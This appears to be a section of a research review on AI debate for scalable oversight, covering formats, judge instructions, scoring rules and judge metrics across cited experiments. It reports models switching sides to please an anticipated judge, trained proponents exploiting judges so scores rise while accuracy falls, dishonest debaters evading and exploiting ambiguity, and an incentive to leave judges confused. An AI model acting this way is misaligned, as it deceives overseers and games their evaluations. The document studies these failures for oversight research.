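The alternative is to put a single solution before the judge, who rules it correct or incorrect. The skeptic then doesn't need its own answer, just as the skeptic in the cubic dispute never had to find the true minimum. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal say they first tried debates between two proponents, each with a solution (*When does debate help a weak judge?*, rewritten June 2026). They dropped this format because debaters whose score depended only on their own answer had no reason to engage with each other.

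When only one solution is being debated, the judge needs a rule for doubtful cases. In American policy debate, a school and college competition, the side that proposes something has the burden of proving it. Elasky and colleagues took the opposite approach when they asked models to judge computer programs. Their prompt told the judge to reject a program only if it failed on a specific input, and to lean towards "correct" when in doubt. It also told the judge to distrust the proponent's defence and to work through an example.

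These instructions did not work as intended. In some debates both sides eventually agreed that the program was correct, but the judge invented a counterexample, often with arithmetic mistakes, and rejected the program. Removing all four instructions raised the judge's score by 8 points in consultancy and hardly changed it in debate. Debate's lead over consultancy fell from 14.0 points to 7.3, so the prompt's wording had accounted for about half of the lead.

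An input that produces the wrong output refutes the claim that a program is correct. Many other claims have no such clear test, so the parties need to agree on one before the debate starts.

Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, describe how hard it was to find good questions for trials they ran at OpenAI in late 2019. They wanted questions with one clearly right answer that attentive judges often got wrong and debaters reliably got right. A question about slinkies caused trouble because videos showed what the toy does, but none of the debaters could explain why. Several other questions turned out to be underspecified, which the team noticed only when they tried to write the dishonest side's argument and found it quite reasonable. Anyone can run the same test on a claim by writing the best case against it and checking whether that case relies on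 reading the words differently.

### A vague claim made debatable

Take the claim "Monitoring an AI agent's reasoning keeps it safe." A proponent can point to a test in which a monitor caught an agent misbehaving, and a skeptic can point to one that it missed. Both would be right, and the judge would have nothing to decide. A debatable version, with invented numbers, might be:

> In a fixed set of 500 transcripts, 100 contain attempted sabotage. Monitor M reads only the agent's written reasoning, and the agent knows about the monitor. M flags at least 90 of the 100 and at most 4 of the other 400.

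The proponent must produce M's output on all 500 transcripts. The skeptic can refute the claim by finding an eleventh missed attempt or a fifth false alarm, by showing that enough transcripts are mislabeled to push either count over its limit, or by showing that the agent did not know about the monitor. The skeptic cannot refute it by arguing that future agents may learn to hide their reasoning, which may well be true but is a different claim.

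The rewritten claim is also much weaker than the original. Even if the proponent shows from the transcripts that the monitor catches 90% of planted sabotage, whether that makes an agent safe to deploy is a separate question that needs its own debate.

### Assigned sides and honest beliefs

When an experimenter assigns the sides, the judge always hears an opposing case, even if both debaters privately agree. But at least one of them may have to argue for something it does not believe.

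Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tested whether models argue more persuasively for the side they believe. They asked four language models, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, each question five times and counted the most common answer as the model's belief. The questions covered moral dilemmas and matters of opinion. Of 300 questions, they kept the 145 on which every model gave the same answer when they reworded the question. The models then debated these questions before a weaker judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku. All four were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed, both in debate and in consultancy.

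When GPT-5 compared individual arguments by the same model, it rated those that went against the model's beliefs as clearer and more relevant than those that agreed with them.

One possible explanation is that the judge shared the debaters' opinions. It chose the same side of a given question about 85% of the time, whichever models were arguing, and Carro and colleagues conclude that its prior beliefs probably played a substantial role. If models from different companies tend to have similar moral views, a debater arguing for its own belief is usually arguing for the judge's belief too. The experiment can't separate the effect of sincerity from the effect of agreeing with the judge. It also can't show whether sincerity makes verdicts more accurate, because the questions had no correct answers.

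If debaters are at a disadvantage when defending answers they don't believe, assigned sides favour the truth only when the debaters believe it. Judge accuracy then rises because one debater has to defend an answer it thinks is false. But if the debaters are copies of a model with a false belief, the copy defending the true answer is at a disadvantage. Repeating the debate with the sides swapped doesn't help, because whichever copy gets the true answer disbelieves it. High judge accuracy on questions the debaters can easily answer, such as questions about a story they have in front of them, is therefore weak evidence of judge accuracy on questions they get wrong.

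### Letting the debaters choose

Debaters who choose their own side may choose one they do not believe. Carro and colleagues described the judge to each model before it chose, and wrote the description so that the judge would seem to disagree with the model. The models then often switched to the side the judge seemed likely to favour, whereas they rarely switched without a description.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, compared assigned and chosen sides on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and reading comprehension. With assigned sides, debate beat consultancy on every task. They caution that consultancy is probably a weak baseline when the adviser has to defend the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) adds the same caveat to its summary of research comparing debate with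 consultancy.

When the adviser in consultancy could choose its answer, the judge found it equally convincing whether the choice was right or wrong. In what Kenton and colleagues call open debate, one debater chose an answer and the other had to oppose it. The judge did slightly worse than in consultancy when the choice was right, and much better when it was wrong. An opponent therefore seems most useful when an adviser sincerely believes something false.

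Elasky and colleagues went further and let the skeptic agree with the proponent. They wanted to compare debate fairly with consultancy, with neither format forcing anyone to defend a view it rejects. A reader who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected that this was "just a scaffolded grader" and that research on scalable oversight needs to test debaters who really oppose each other. Elasky and colleagues accepted that their format is not adversarial. If the format were used in training, the reward each side received for agreeing would matter a great deal. Freedom to agree also affected the kind of mistakes the skeptics made. They mostly approved wrong solutions and seldom invented faults.

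*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces opposed sides with advisers who try to settle their disagreement themselves. If they can't, they isolate the exact point on which they differ and give it to the judge. The paper includes a proof that, under its assumptions about how much more capable the advisers are, this works better than competitive debate when the judge is weak. One risk is that advisers who share a mistake will agree on it, and the judge won't know there was anything to check.

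### Speeches, quotations and questions

If the debaters take turns, the second speaker can answer everything the first has said, but nobody can answer the second speaker's final speech. Carro and colleagues found that speaking second gave a large advantage in five of their six pairings of models. This finding fits Kovařík and Carey's proof that moving second helps in a simpler game.

The usual remedy is for the debaters to write their speeches at the same time, seeing only what the other said in earlier rounds. The judge still has to read one speech before the other, so Khan and colleagues had their model judges decide each debate twice, once in each order. Michael and colleagues had the debaters write their opening speeches at the same time and then take turns. They showed the judge each pair of speeches only when both were ready, because dishonest debaters often took longer and the delay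 could have given them away.

Simultaneous speeches don't stop a debater from saving its best argument for the last round. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, a May 2026 post by a former competitive debater, recommends two rules from policy debate. Nobody may introduce new arguments in the closing speeches, and the side with the burden of proof speaks last. In a reply, Elasky suggested that debaters could present their whole case at the start and afterwards raise only points that respond to something new. Another idea was to let a debater give up part of its reward in exchange for an extra round.

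Elasky pointed out that requiring a complete opening case rules out arguments too long to write down, as doubly-efficient debate does. He also doubted that competitive debate has much more to offer as a model, since competitors have spent decades exploiting its rules. Policy debaters, for example, speak at around 300 words a minute to fit in more arguments.

Judges who cannot see the evidence need protection against invented evidence. In Khan and colleagues' debates, a program compared every quotation with the story and marked it as verified only if it matched exactly, and the judge was told to trust only verified quotations. Michael and colleagues let each debater write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of verified quotation, so one round could reveal up to 1.8% of an average story. A verified quotation can still mislead by leaving out what comes next, but the opponent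 can then quote the missing part. In other fields, program output or entries in an experiment's log could take the place of verified quotations.

Word limits keep comparisons fair, because model judges tend to prefer longer arguments. Khan and colleagues allowed each debater 150 words per speech over three rounds and gave the lone adviser in a consultancy 300, so the judge read at most 900 words either way. Human judges were right 88% of the time after debate and 78% after consultancy, while model judges were right 76% and 54% of the time.

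It is less clear that judges benefit from asking questions. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, judges could comment after each round and decide when to stop, with a small penalty for every extra round. In a third of the debates they got wrong, they had stopped too early, either after one round or immediately after changing their minds, so nobody could respond to their final reasoning. Elasky and colleagues let a model judge ask questions and found no significant effect on its accuracy.

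### Evasion in free-form debates

The OpenAI trials in 2019 began with almost no structure. Two people argued about a physics problem in short messages, with one defending a wrong answer. Barnes and colleagues wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. Free-form debates did not meet this target, even when smart and motivated judges spent about an hour on each.

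Dishonest debaters could usually avoid committing to a position by ignoring questions, pretending not to understand them, or asking a question in return. In one debate about a melting iceberg, the honest debater asked what would happen if the ice's density were uneven. The dishonest debater asked what "varying density" meant and demanded an explanation of something else. Judges lost track of which objections had been answered. Dishonest debaters also did well when they were the first to propose a way of analysing the problem. Everything they said afterwards could be true within a misleading framework, and the honest side spent its time attacking that framework instead of presenting its own case.

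Barnes and colleagues responded by forcing the debate to narrow:

1. Both debaters simultaneously support their position with two to four claims, in at most 250 characters.
2. Both raise objections to the other's argument, again within 250 characters.
3. Each debater accepts or challenges the objections to its own argument. An accepted objection becomes part of the argument.
4. One challenged objection becomes the topic of the next round.
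5. When no challenged objections remain, or the debate reaches its maximum number of rounds, the judge decides the last dispute. Whoever wins it wins the whole debate.

The judge assumes that at least one debater is completely honest, so a debater caught lying loses, and anything both debaters accept counts as true.

This made evasion harder but exposed a problem with ambiguity. One question was what happens to the water level when floating ice containing an air bubble melts. The level stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water and the air weighs almost nothing. A dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the water spills over.

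If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, because more of the ice is now under water. But that ice only takes up room that the air occupied before, so no water spills. If "the iceberg" includes the air, an increase in its displacement would make the water spill, but its displacement doesn't increase. The debater used whichever meaning suited the step under attack, and the honest side found it hard to explain the trick to a judge in 250 characters. The claim about monitoring is open to the same trick, because "it catches sabotage" can mean "in our tests" when the skeptic asks for evidence and "in deployment" when the proponent draws its conclusion.

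The team's solution was cross-examination. A debater may question a copy of its opponent from an earlier point in the debate, before the opponent knew which step the debater would attack. Here the honest debater asks whether "the iceberg" includes the air. If the copy says no, the honest debater attacks the step from displacement to spilling. If it says yes, the honest debater attacks the claim that displacement increases. If different copies give different answers, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction.

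An AI system can be copied in this way by rerunning it on the earlier part of the transcript. For human debaters, Barnes and colleagues proposed teams of two, with one partner out of the room, but had not tried this. In theory, cross-examination extends what debate can decide from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that contains PSPACE and includes problems with exponentially long solutions.

The team thought cross-examination helped in practice, but they had tested it mostly on themselves and reported no accuracy figures. It also can't solve the problem of obfuscated arguments, because questioning a liar's earlier self reveals what the liar meant, and the liar may not know where the flaw is either.

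### When a critique helps the judge

Elasky and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on which parts of a debate help. They used existing models without training them to debate. One copy of a model wrote a solution, and a second copy read it, decided whether to agree and explained why. The two copies then exchanged simultaneous speeches, and a weaker model from the same family ruled on the solution.

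The tasks were competitive programming problems, olympiad-level mathematics, and ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which require inferring a rule from example grids and applying it to a new one. Each judge worked under four conditions: seeing the solution alone, the solution with further speeches by the proponent (consultancy), the solution with a single critique, or the full debate.

The scores below are macro-F1 on a scale from 0 to 100, where random guessing gives about 50. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for correct and incorrect solutions. F1 for incorrect solutions combines the share of solutions the judge calls incorrect that really are incorrect with the share of all incorrect solutions that the judge catches. F1 for correct solutions works the same way.

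| Task | Debaters / judge | Solution alone | Consultancy | One critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 71.9 | 76.6 | 89.6 | 90.6 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 62.1 | 61.5 | 76.1 | 77.3 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 78.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 72.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 73.9 |
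| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 70.9 | 69.0 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 72.7 | 74.6 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 62.5 | 57.5 |

Elasky and colleagues count five of the eight rows as successes because full debate beat consultancy by 6 to 16 points in those rows and by little or nothing in the other three. Plain accuracy rose less in the five rows, by 2.5 to 10.9 points, and researchers disagree about which measure is fairer.

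Debate's results are weaker when compared with showing the judge the solution alone, which is probably the comparison someone would make when deciding whether to add a skeptic. Debate raised the judge's score by 15 to 19 points in three rows and by 5 in another, made almost no difference in three, and lowered it by 5 in the last. In mathematics, much of debate's lead over consultancy arose because hearing the proponent defend its solution in consultancy lowered the judge's score by 7 to 11 points.

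Success in the code and puzzle rows depended on whether the skeptic could tell correct solutions from incorrect ones better than the judge could alone. In the three successful pairs it could, and the judge's score rose to within 3 points of the skeptic's. In the gpt-oss pair the skeptic was slightly worse than the judge, and in the smaller Qwen pair it was only 0.7 points better, so neither skeptic could help its judge much. Every model, including those in the unsuccessful pairs, was better at checking solutions than at writing them, so that advantage alone was not enough.

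Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but another test supports it. Elasky and colleagues replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge on the programming problems with Qwen3.5-122B, the same model as the debaters. The judge's score rose from 69.2 to 80.5 in consultancy but stayed at about 83 in debate. Debate's lead shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3 because the better judge could find most of the errors without help.

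More text from the proponent's side does not have the same effect. When Elasky and colleagues gave the judge two independent advisers, each defending its own solution to the programming problem, the larger Qwen pair did not improve significantly and the smaller pair did 5.6 points worse.

The judge also has to check what the skeptic says. A review of transcripts with correct verdicts found that judges in the successful code and puzzle pairs did some checking of their own in at least 91% of debates. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82% of consultancies but only 31% of debates, where it tended to summarise the two sides instead.

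However, checking did not make judges independent of the skeptic. The Qwen3.5-35B judge recognised 87.5% of the cases it should have (its recall) when the skeptic was right, but 46.6% when the skeptic was wrong. Recall fell from 90.3% to 56.4% for the gpt-oss judge and from 77.5% to 52.2% for Qwen3-4B. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the questions that skeptics get wrong are probably harder, but Elasky and colleagues still suspect that their judges were mostly rubber-stamping the skeptic's view, even though the prompt told them to check it. The high checking rates are compatible with this, since they cover only the verdicts that judges got right. Judge and skeptic also came from the same model family in every pair, so they may make the same mistakes.

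In the successful code and puzzle pairs, judges gave the same verdict with and without the speeches after the first critique 94% to 99% of the time. A single critique is therefore a shorter substitute for a full debate when the goal is to label solutions. Rebuttals could still be useful in training, which this experiment did not test.

### Debate against two one-sided speeches

An older experiment had already raised doubts about how much the debaters' replies matter. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained a small Llama model to debate questions about stories that the judge could not read. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo that they had trained on human verdicts. They compared debate with three kinds of consultancy:

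| What the judge saw | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| One adviser, arguing for the right answer half the time | 68% |
| An adviser for each answer, judged separately, with the two scores averaged | 72% |
| An adviser for each answer, side by side, neither having seen the other's speeches | 75% |
| A debate in which each side could reply to the other | 77% |

Debate beat a single adviser by 9 points, but 7 of those came from letting the judge hear and compare a case for each answer, and only 2 came from debate itself, including the chance to reply. One-round debates, in which nobody could reply, were as accurate as two-round debates. Arnesen and colleagues conclude that either their debaters were not meaningfully refuting each other or the judge was not benefiting when they did. The first explanation is plausible because the debaters had only eight billion parameters.

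Two one-sided speeches worked much better here than the two independent advisers did on programming problems, probably because of what the second speaker contributed. Arnesen and colleagues' advisers defended opposite answers and quoted different passages from a story hidden from the judge, so the second speech added new evidence. In the programming experiment, the judge could already see the whole problem and the solution but needed someone to look for the bug. The skeptic does that in a critique, which is already a reply because the skeptic writes it after reading the solution.

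Proponents may also have had little to rebut in that experiment. Skeptics were free to agree and seldom raised false objections, so proponents with correct solutions seldom had to defend them. A skeptic who had to object every time would give proponents more to rebut. But Kenton and colleagues required one side to oppose the other and also found that the number of turns made little difference.

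## Turning arguments into a score

A judge can score a debate by which side argued better or by which side is right. Competitive debating uses the first standard. The Arizona Board of Regents (2024) advises debate judges to vote for the team with the best argument even if they disagree with it. This is fair in a contest of skill, where nobody should lose for having drawn the unpopular side, but it is a poor way to settle a technical claim, because a good debater can argue well for something false.

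Michael and colleagues told their judges to work out which answer the question's writer had marked as correct. A debater caught in a falsehood did not automatically lose, because debaters defending the right answer sometimes misread the story, and at least one of them lied on purpose, thinking it would help. Judges still usually ruled against a debater caught in an obvious lie.

The judge in Kenton and colleagues' training experiment ruled only on whether the proponent's final answer was correct. Under this rule, a skeptic who exposes faulty reasoning should still lose if the proponent's answer is right. The judge can know that it is right only by working out the answer alone, which is much harder than checking one step of the reasoning.

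### A verdict or a share of votes

The simplest score gives the winner 1 and the loser 0. The winner gets the same score whether the judge is 51% or 99% sure, so a debater gains nothing by making the judge more confident than a win requires. The score is also noisy, because a model judge may give a different verdict if asked again.

Kenton and colleagues reduced the noise in the score by scoring each debater on its share of eight of the judge's votes. If the judge would approve a solution 75% of the time, a single vote has a standard deviation of 0.43, and the average of eight has one of 0.15. This scoring makes the debate a constant-sum game, and subtracting a half from each share would make it zero-sum without changing the best strategies.

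The share of votes shows how consistently the judge reaches a verdict, not how likely the verdict is to be right. If the judge misreads a problem in the same way every time, a wrong solution gets eight votes out of eight. When Kenton and colleagues trained a proponent without a skeptic, its share of the votes kept rising while its accuracy fell.

They also tried showing the judge two solutions and rewarding the one it preferred. The model learned to exploit this even faster, because the judge's preference depended on things other than correctness. A pairwise comparison also produces a winner when both solutions are wrong.

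A constant-sum reward gives the skeptic almost nothing for confirming a correct solution. Elasky and colleagues let the skeptic agree with the proponent and propose a different training reward. If the two disagree, one gains and the other loses. If they agree, they get nothing when they are right and both lose when they are wrong. To apply that penalty without an answer key, the judge would have to overrule two stronger models that agree, with nobody pointing out the mistake. The judge could also be allowed to call a draw, but in Kenton and colleagues' preliminary trials this did no better than training without a skeptic.

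### A probability

A judge who gives a probability can express doubt, but needs a reason to report it honestly. Suppose the judge's score is the probability they gave to the correct answer. A judge who is 80% sure has an expected score of 0.68 if they say 80% (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) and 0.80 if they say 100%, so the judge does better by exaggerating. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, a judge gets the highest expected score only by reporting exactly what they believe.

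Michael and colleagues used a logarithmic rule:

score = log₂(p) − 0.05t

Here p is the probability that the judge finally gives to the correct answer, and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue the debate. Leaving out the second term, a judge who believes that one answer has an 80% chance of being correct faces these scores:

| Reported probability | Score if that answer is correct | Score if it is wrong | Expected score |
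|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 80% | −0.32 | −2.32 | −0.72 |
| 99% | −0.01 | −6.64 | −1.34 |

The honest report scores best, and claiming near-certainty scores worse than admitting to no opinion. Honesty is best for any belief q, because the expected score, q log₂(p) + (1 − q) log₂(1 − p), peaks when the reported probability p equals q. The penalty for extra rounds is the same whatever probability the judge reports, so it affects only when to stop. For an undecided judge, another round justifies its 0.05 penalty only if it is likely to bring them to about 63% for one answer or the other.

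A judge who said 50% at the start and stopped would score −1. The actual judges averaged −0.89 after debates between people, but −1.24 after consultancy with a human adviser. With GPT-4 arguing, they averaged −1.20 after debate and −1.16 after consultancy. So in three of the four settings the judges scored worse than someone with no opinion, even though they picked the right answer 74% to 80% of the time.

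Michael and colleagues attribute the judges' low scores to the penalty for extra rounds, but that penalty came to only about 0.15 per session. Overconfidence must have lowered scores at least as much. A judge who is right 74% of the time averages −0.83 by always saying 74%, but −1.18 by always saying 95%. Even after debates between people, judges who were at least 95% sure were right only 88% of the time.

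The logarithmic rule gives a score of minus infinity to a judge who assigns zero probability to the correct answer. For this reason, *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) recommends the Brier score, which penalises the squared difference between the probability and the outcome. A judge who gives an answer 80% receives a penalty of 0.04 if it is correct and 0.64 if it is wrong, and the penalty never exceeds 1. The Brier score is also proper, meaning that judges minimise their expected penalty by reporting the probability they actually believe.

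Both rules require an answer key, so nobody can apply them to an open dispute. Practice questions with known answers can show whether the claims a judge rates at 80% turn out to be true about 80% of the time. A proper rule rewards judges for reporting their beliefs honestly, but those beliefs may still be wrong if a good speaker has misled them.

Debaters can be scored without an answer key. Michael and colleagues gave each debater the logarithm of the judge's final probability for that debater's answer. This score is not constant-sum, and the total is highest when the judge is undecided. At 50–50 both debaters get −1, for a total of −2. At 80–20 they get −0.32 and −2.32, for a total of −2.64. Each debater would therefore prefer a certain 50% to an even chance of 80% or 20%, which gives both an incentive to leave the judge confused. People competing for a place on a leaderboard may never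 notice this incentive, but a model trained on the score might learn to act on it.

The debaters' confidence can't replace the judge's. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) ran 60 policy debates among ten language models and had each model privately estimate its chance of winning. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides put their chances above 75%. The average estimate rose from 72.9% after the opening speeches to 83.3% by the end, even as the models heard the opposing case.

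### Points on a rubric

A rubric divides the judgement into separate criteria. Prasad and Nguyen's rubric had five: engaging with the opponent's exact claims, quality of evidence, valid logic, answering every argument, and comparing the impact of the two cases. A rubric shows debaters what to improve and where two judges disagree. But most of these criteria measure how well a side argued, and adding up the points can hide the score on the criterion that settles whether the claim is true.

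Take an invented debate about a program. The proponent claims that it sorts every list of numbers correctly. The skeptic runs it on the list 3, 3, 1 and gets back 1, 3, with one of the threes missing. The judge marks both sides out of ten:

| Criterion | Proponent | Skeptic |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 8 | 6 |
| Organisation | 8 | 6 |
| Use of evidence | 9 | 6 |
| Replies to the other side | 7 | 6 |
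| Whether the central argument holds | 2 | 9 |
| Total | 34 | 33 |

The proponent wins by one point, although the claim is false. The proponent's small leads on the first four criteria add up to 8 points, while the skeptic leads by only 7 for the counterexample. Adding the marks lets good organisation make up for a failed argument. That may be reasonable when comparing speeches, but one counterexample is enough to make a claim about every list false.

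Giving the last criterion more weight helps only up to a point. Doubling it makes the score 42 to 36 in the skeptic's favour. But a proponent who led by ten points on each of the other four criteria would still win unless the last one counted nearly six times as much as each of them. At that weight, the others would rarely matter. Having the judge check the counterexample first and, if it is real, rule for the skeptic regardless of the other marks would be simpler. The marks can still serve as feedback.

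Many claims, such as the claim that the evidence on balance favours one explanation, have no single decisive test. The judge then has to weigh several considerations, and a rubric is more useful. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, in *A Data Blueprint for Adjudicating AI Debate*, recommend recording the judge's reasons with every verdict so that others can audit them. In the sorting example, the reasons would show that the judge had accepted the counterexample and then ruled against it.

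### The shift in an audience's opinion

In an Oxford-style public debate, the audience votes before and after, and the side that gains more percentage points wins. Open to Debate's *What Is The Oxford-Style Debate Format?* describes a debate on whether globalisation has undermined America's working class. The side against the motion won, with its share of the live audience rising from 45% to 61%.

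The winners there also ended up with a majority, but the rule doesn't require one. *Winning a Debate*, an analysis of the Intelligence Squared debates, which use the same rule, describes a case in which one side goes from 40% to 45% and the other from 35% to 43%. The second side wins, though it still has fewer supporters. The gap can be much larger, as in this invented vote:

| | Before | After | Change |
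|---|---|---|---|
| For | 10% | 28% | +18 |
| Against | 70% | 72% | +2 |
| Undecided | 20% | 0% | −20 |

The side in favour wins easily, although 72% of the audience rejects its position.

The rule favors a side that starts with few supporters. Econlib points out that a side nobody agrees with at the start cannot lose, and the economist Robin Hanson found that defending a position that is unpopular at the start is one of the best predictors of winning. A side that starts with 90% support can gain at most 10 points, about the same as the average winning shift of 10.3 points that Open to Debate reports.

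The first vote is also unreliable. The economist Alex Tabarrok thinks that implausibly many people call themselves undecided at the start. In one debate about whether it is wrong to pay for sex, 30% did. Anyone who already supports a side but first votes "undecided" adds to that side's apparent gain.

A shift may also have little to do with the audience's actual decisions. Open to Debate applied the rule to a 2016 presidential debate and named Hillary Clinton the winner, but reported that the debate had apparently not led anyone in its audience to vote for a different candidate.

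Organisers have also scored public debates on AI risk in this way. The result shows which side persuaded more people at the event. When researchers have an answer key, they can check whether judges moved towards the truth, as Carro and colleagues did with their human judges. Without one, they can't distinguish a shift towards the truth from a shift towards a mistake.

### Why a reply can count for more than an equal argument

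Rubrics and tallies usually give an argument the same weight regardless of what it answers. In *Debates and Decisions*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) showed that a judge can do better by letting the weight of a reply depend on the argument it answers.

Thirty-eight students at Tel Aviv University were asked to imagine arguing that education had improved in most of the world's capitals. Their opponent had proved that it had got worse in Bangkok. They had equally good evidence of improvement in Mexico City, Manila, Cairo and Brussels, but time to mention only one. Half chose Manila, and no other city got more than 21%. When the opponent's city was Amsterdam, 78% of another 62 students chose Brussels.

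Students might have assumed that neighbouring cities have similar schools, so a third version used two competing television channels instead. An expert has named the better channel for each weekday. The opponent cites Tuesday, when the opponent's channel is better. The student can reply with Wednesday or Thursday, both of which favour the student's channel. Of 58 students, 69% chose Wednesday.

This can make sense, although it looks like a fallacy because Thursday's report is just as informative. To show this, Glazer and Rubinstein analysed a model with the same structure. Each of the five days favours channel A or channel B, all 32 combinations are equally likely, and the listener wants to pick the channel that wins more days. Each channel has an advocate who knows all five reports, cannot lie, and cites only days that favour their own channel. The listener has time for two reports in total.

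A listener who hears one report from each side and simply counts them will nearly always have a tie. In 30 of the 32 combinations, both channels have at least one good day, so the listener has to guess and will be wrong about 15 times. Glazer and Rubinstein found a rule that is wrong only three times. A's advocate speaks first, and B's advocate wins only by giving one of the specified replies:

| A's advocate cites | B's advocate must reply with |
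|---|---|
| Monday | Tuesday |
| Tuesday | Wednesday or Friday |
| Wednesday | Thursday |
| Thursday | Tuesday or Friday |
| Friday | Monday or Thursday |

Suppose A's advocate cites Monday and B's replies with Wednesday. The listener can infer that Tuesday favours A, because otherwise B's advocate would have cited it. A then needs only one of the two remaining days for a majority, and has a 75% chance of getting it. The reply therefore loses, even though Wednesday's report is as good as any other.

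The order of presentation also matters. Between Monday and Wednesday, whichever day A's advocate opens with wins, so giving each day a fixed number of points could not produce both results.

If the advocates have to speak at the same time, even the best rule makes five mistakes on average. If only one of them speaks and cites two days, the best rule makes four. In this model, adding a second speaker who cannot respond to the first therefore leads to more mistakes.

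The model depends on strong assumptions, in particular that nobody can lie and that both advocates know the rule. Glazer and Rubinstein say they are not offering a general theory of debate, and they don't expect people to use a rule as intricate as the one in the table. A rule that people could easily put into words makes seven mistakes. It requires an argument about a Far Eastern city to be answered with one about another Far Eastern city, and an argument about any other city to be answered with one about a city outside the Far East.

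Still, the model supports giving extra weight to replies that address the opponent's point. If a skeptic shows that a program fails on a particular input and the proponent responds by praising its speed, the judge has some reason to think the proponent has no answer. The inference is weaker if a word limit or lack of skill could explain why the proponent didn't address the failure.

Glazer and Rubinstein also describe a debate that never reaches the wrong result. A's advocate names three days that he claims favour A, and B's advocate wins only by showing that one of them does not. The listener checks only one report, much as in the debate over the sum of 1,024 numbers. Glazer and Rubinstein set this version aside because they wanted to study arguments and counterarguments. Another version that never reaches the wrong result lets the first speaker concede a day to the other side.

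### Measuring the judge

Researchers need to assess the judge as well as score the debaters. Accuracy, the obvious measure, can overstate the skill of a judge who doesn't evaluate the arguments. If a proponent submits 1,000 solutions, 608 of them correct, a judge who approves them all is 60.8% accurate.

Macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two verdicts, gives this judge a low score of 0.378. The F1 score for a verdict is 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of times the judge gave that verdict correctly, FP the number of times the judge gave it wrongly, and FN the number of times the judge should have given it but did not. For "correct" this is 1,216/(1,216 + 392), or 0.756. For "incorrect" it is 0, because the judge never gives that verdict.

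Elasky and colleagues use these figures to defend their choice of macro-F1, and present them as the result of consultancy with the two Claude Opus models. In their results table, that judge has a macro-F1 of 0.615, so it must have rejected some solutions. The arithmetic is still right for any judge who always agrees.

The reader who called the format a scaffolded grader also objected that macro-F1 favours judges who divide their verdicts more evenly, even if they know nothing. If debate makes a judge less inclined to agree with the proponent, macro-F1 can rise even though the judge is still guessing. The reader gave the example of a judge who guesses at random when half of the solutions are correct, approving 50% of them after debate and 90% after consultancy. The reader put the scores at 0.5 for debate and 0.18 for consultancy. The 0.18 is roughly the F1 for rejections alone, and the macro-F1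 would be 0.40, but debate would still lead by ten points with no difference in skill.

The same thing happens with the 1,000 solutions:

| Judge | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Youden's J | Matthews correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 60.8% | 0.378 | 0 | undefined, usually counted as 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 50.0% | 0.494 | 0 | 0 |
| Approves 80% of correct solutions and 50% of wrong ones | 68.2% | 0.653 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

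The first two judges know equally little, but one scores higher on accuracy and the other on macro-F1. Youden's J is the share of correct solutions the judge approves, plus the share of wrong ones the judge rejects, minus 1. It is 0 for any judge who guesses, however often that judge approves a solution.

Elasky and colleagues accepted that the objection was right in principle and tested how much it mattered. On the programming problems, the judge in the larger Qwen pair approved 79.0% of solutions after debate and 86.4% after consultancy. Approving solutions at random at those rates would score 0.498 and 0.487, a difference of about one point, while the real judge's scores differed by 14 points. Elasky and colleagues also recalculated their results with Youden's J, and debate's lead remained statistically significant in all five comparisons they had counted as successes. Balanced accuracy,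 which averages the judge's accuracy on correct and on wrong solutions, rose by 5.8 to 14.3 points in those five and did not change significantly in the other three.

This answer is convincing for their data, but the objection still applies to any comparison that reports only macro-F1. It is safer to report scores for correct and wrong solutions separately. In Elasky and colleagues' three successful code and puzzle pairs, F1 rose by 21 to 25 points for wrong solutions and by only 4 to 7 for correct ones. Debate mainly helped the judge catch mistakes, which readers can't see from the average alone.

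Kenton and colleagues chose the Matthews correlation coefficient instead:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of correct solutions the judge approves, TN the number of wrong ones the judge rejects, FP the number of wrong ones the judge approves, and FN the number of correct ones the judge rejects. The coefficient ranges from −1 (every verdict wrong) to 1 (every verdict right), with 0 for guessing. If the judge approves everything, the last bracket is zero and the formula is undefined.

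Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) because it is less sensitive than accuracy to the mix of correct and wrong solutions, which changes during training. Their proponent started at just under 67% correct and reached about 75% with debate. A judge who approved every solution would have gained the same amount of accuracy without getting any better at judging. They treat a falling MCC during training as the sign that the model is exploiting its judge.

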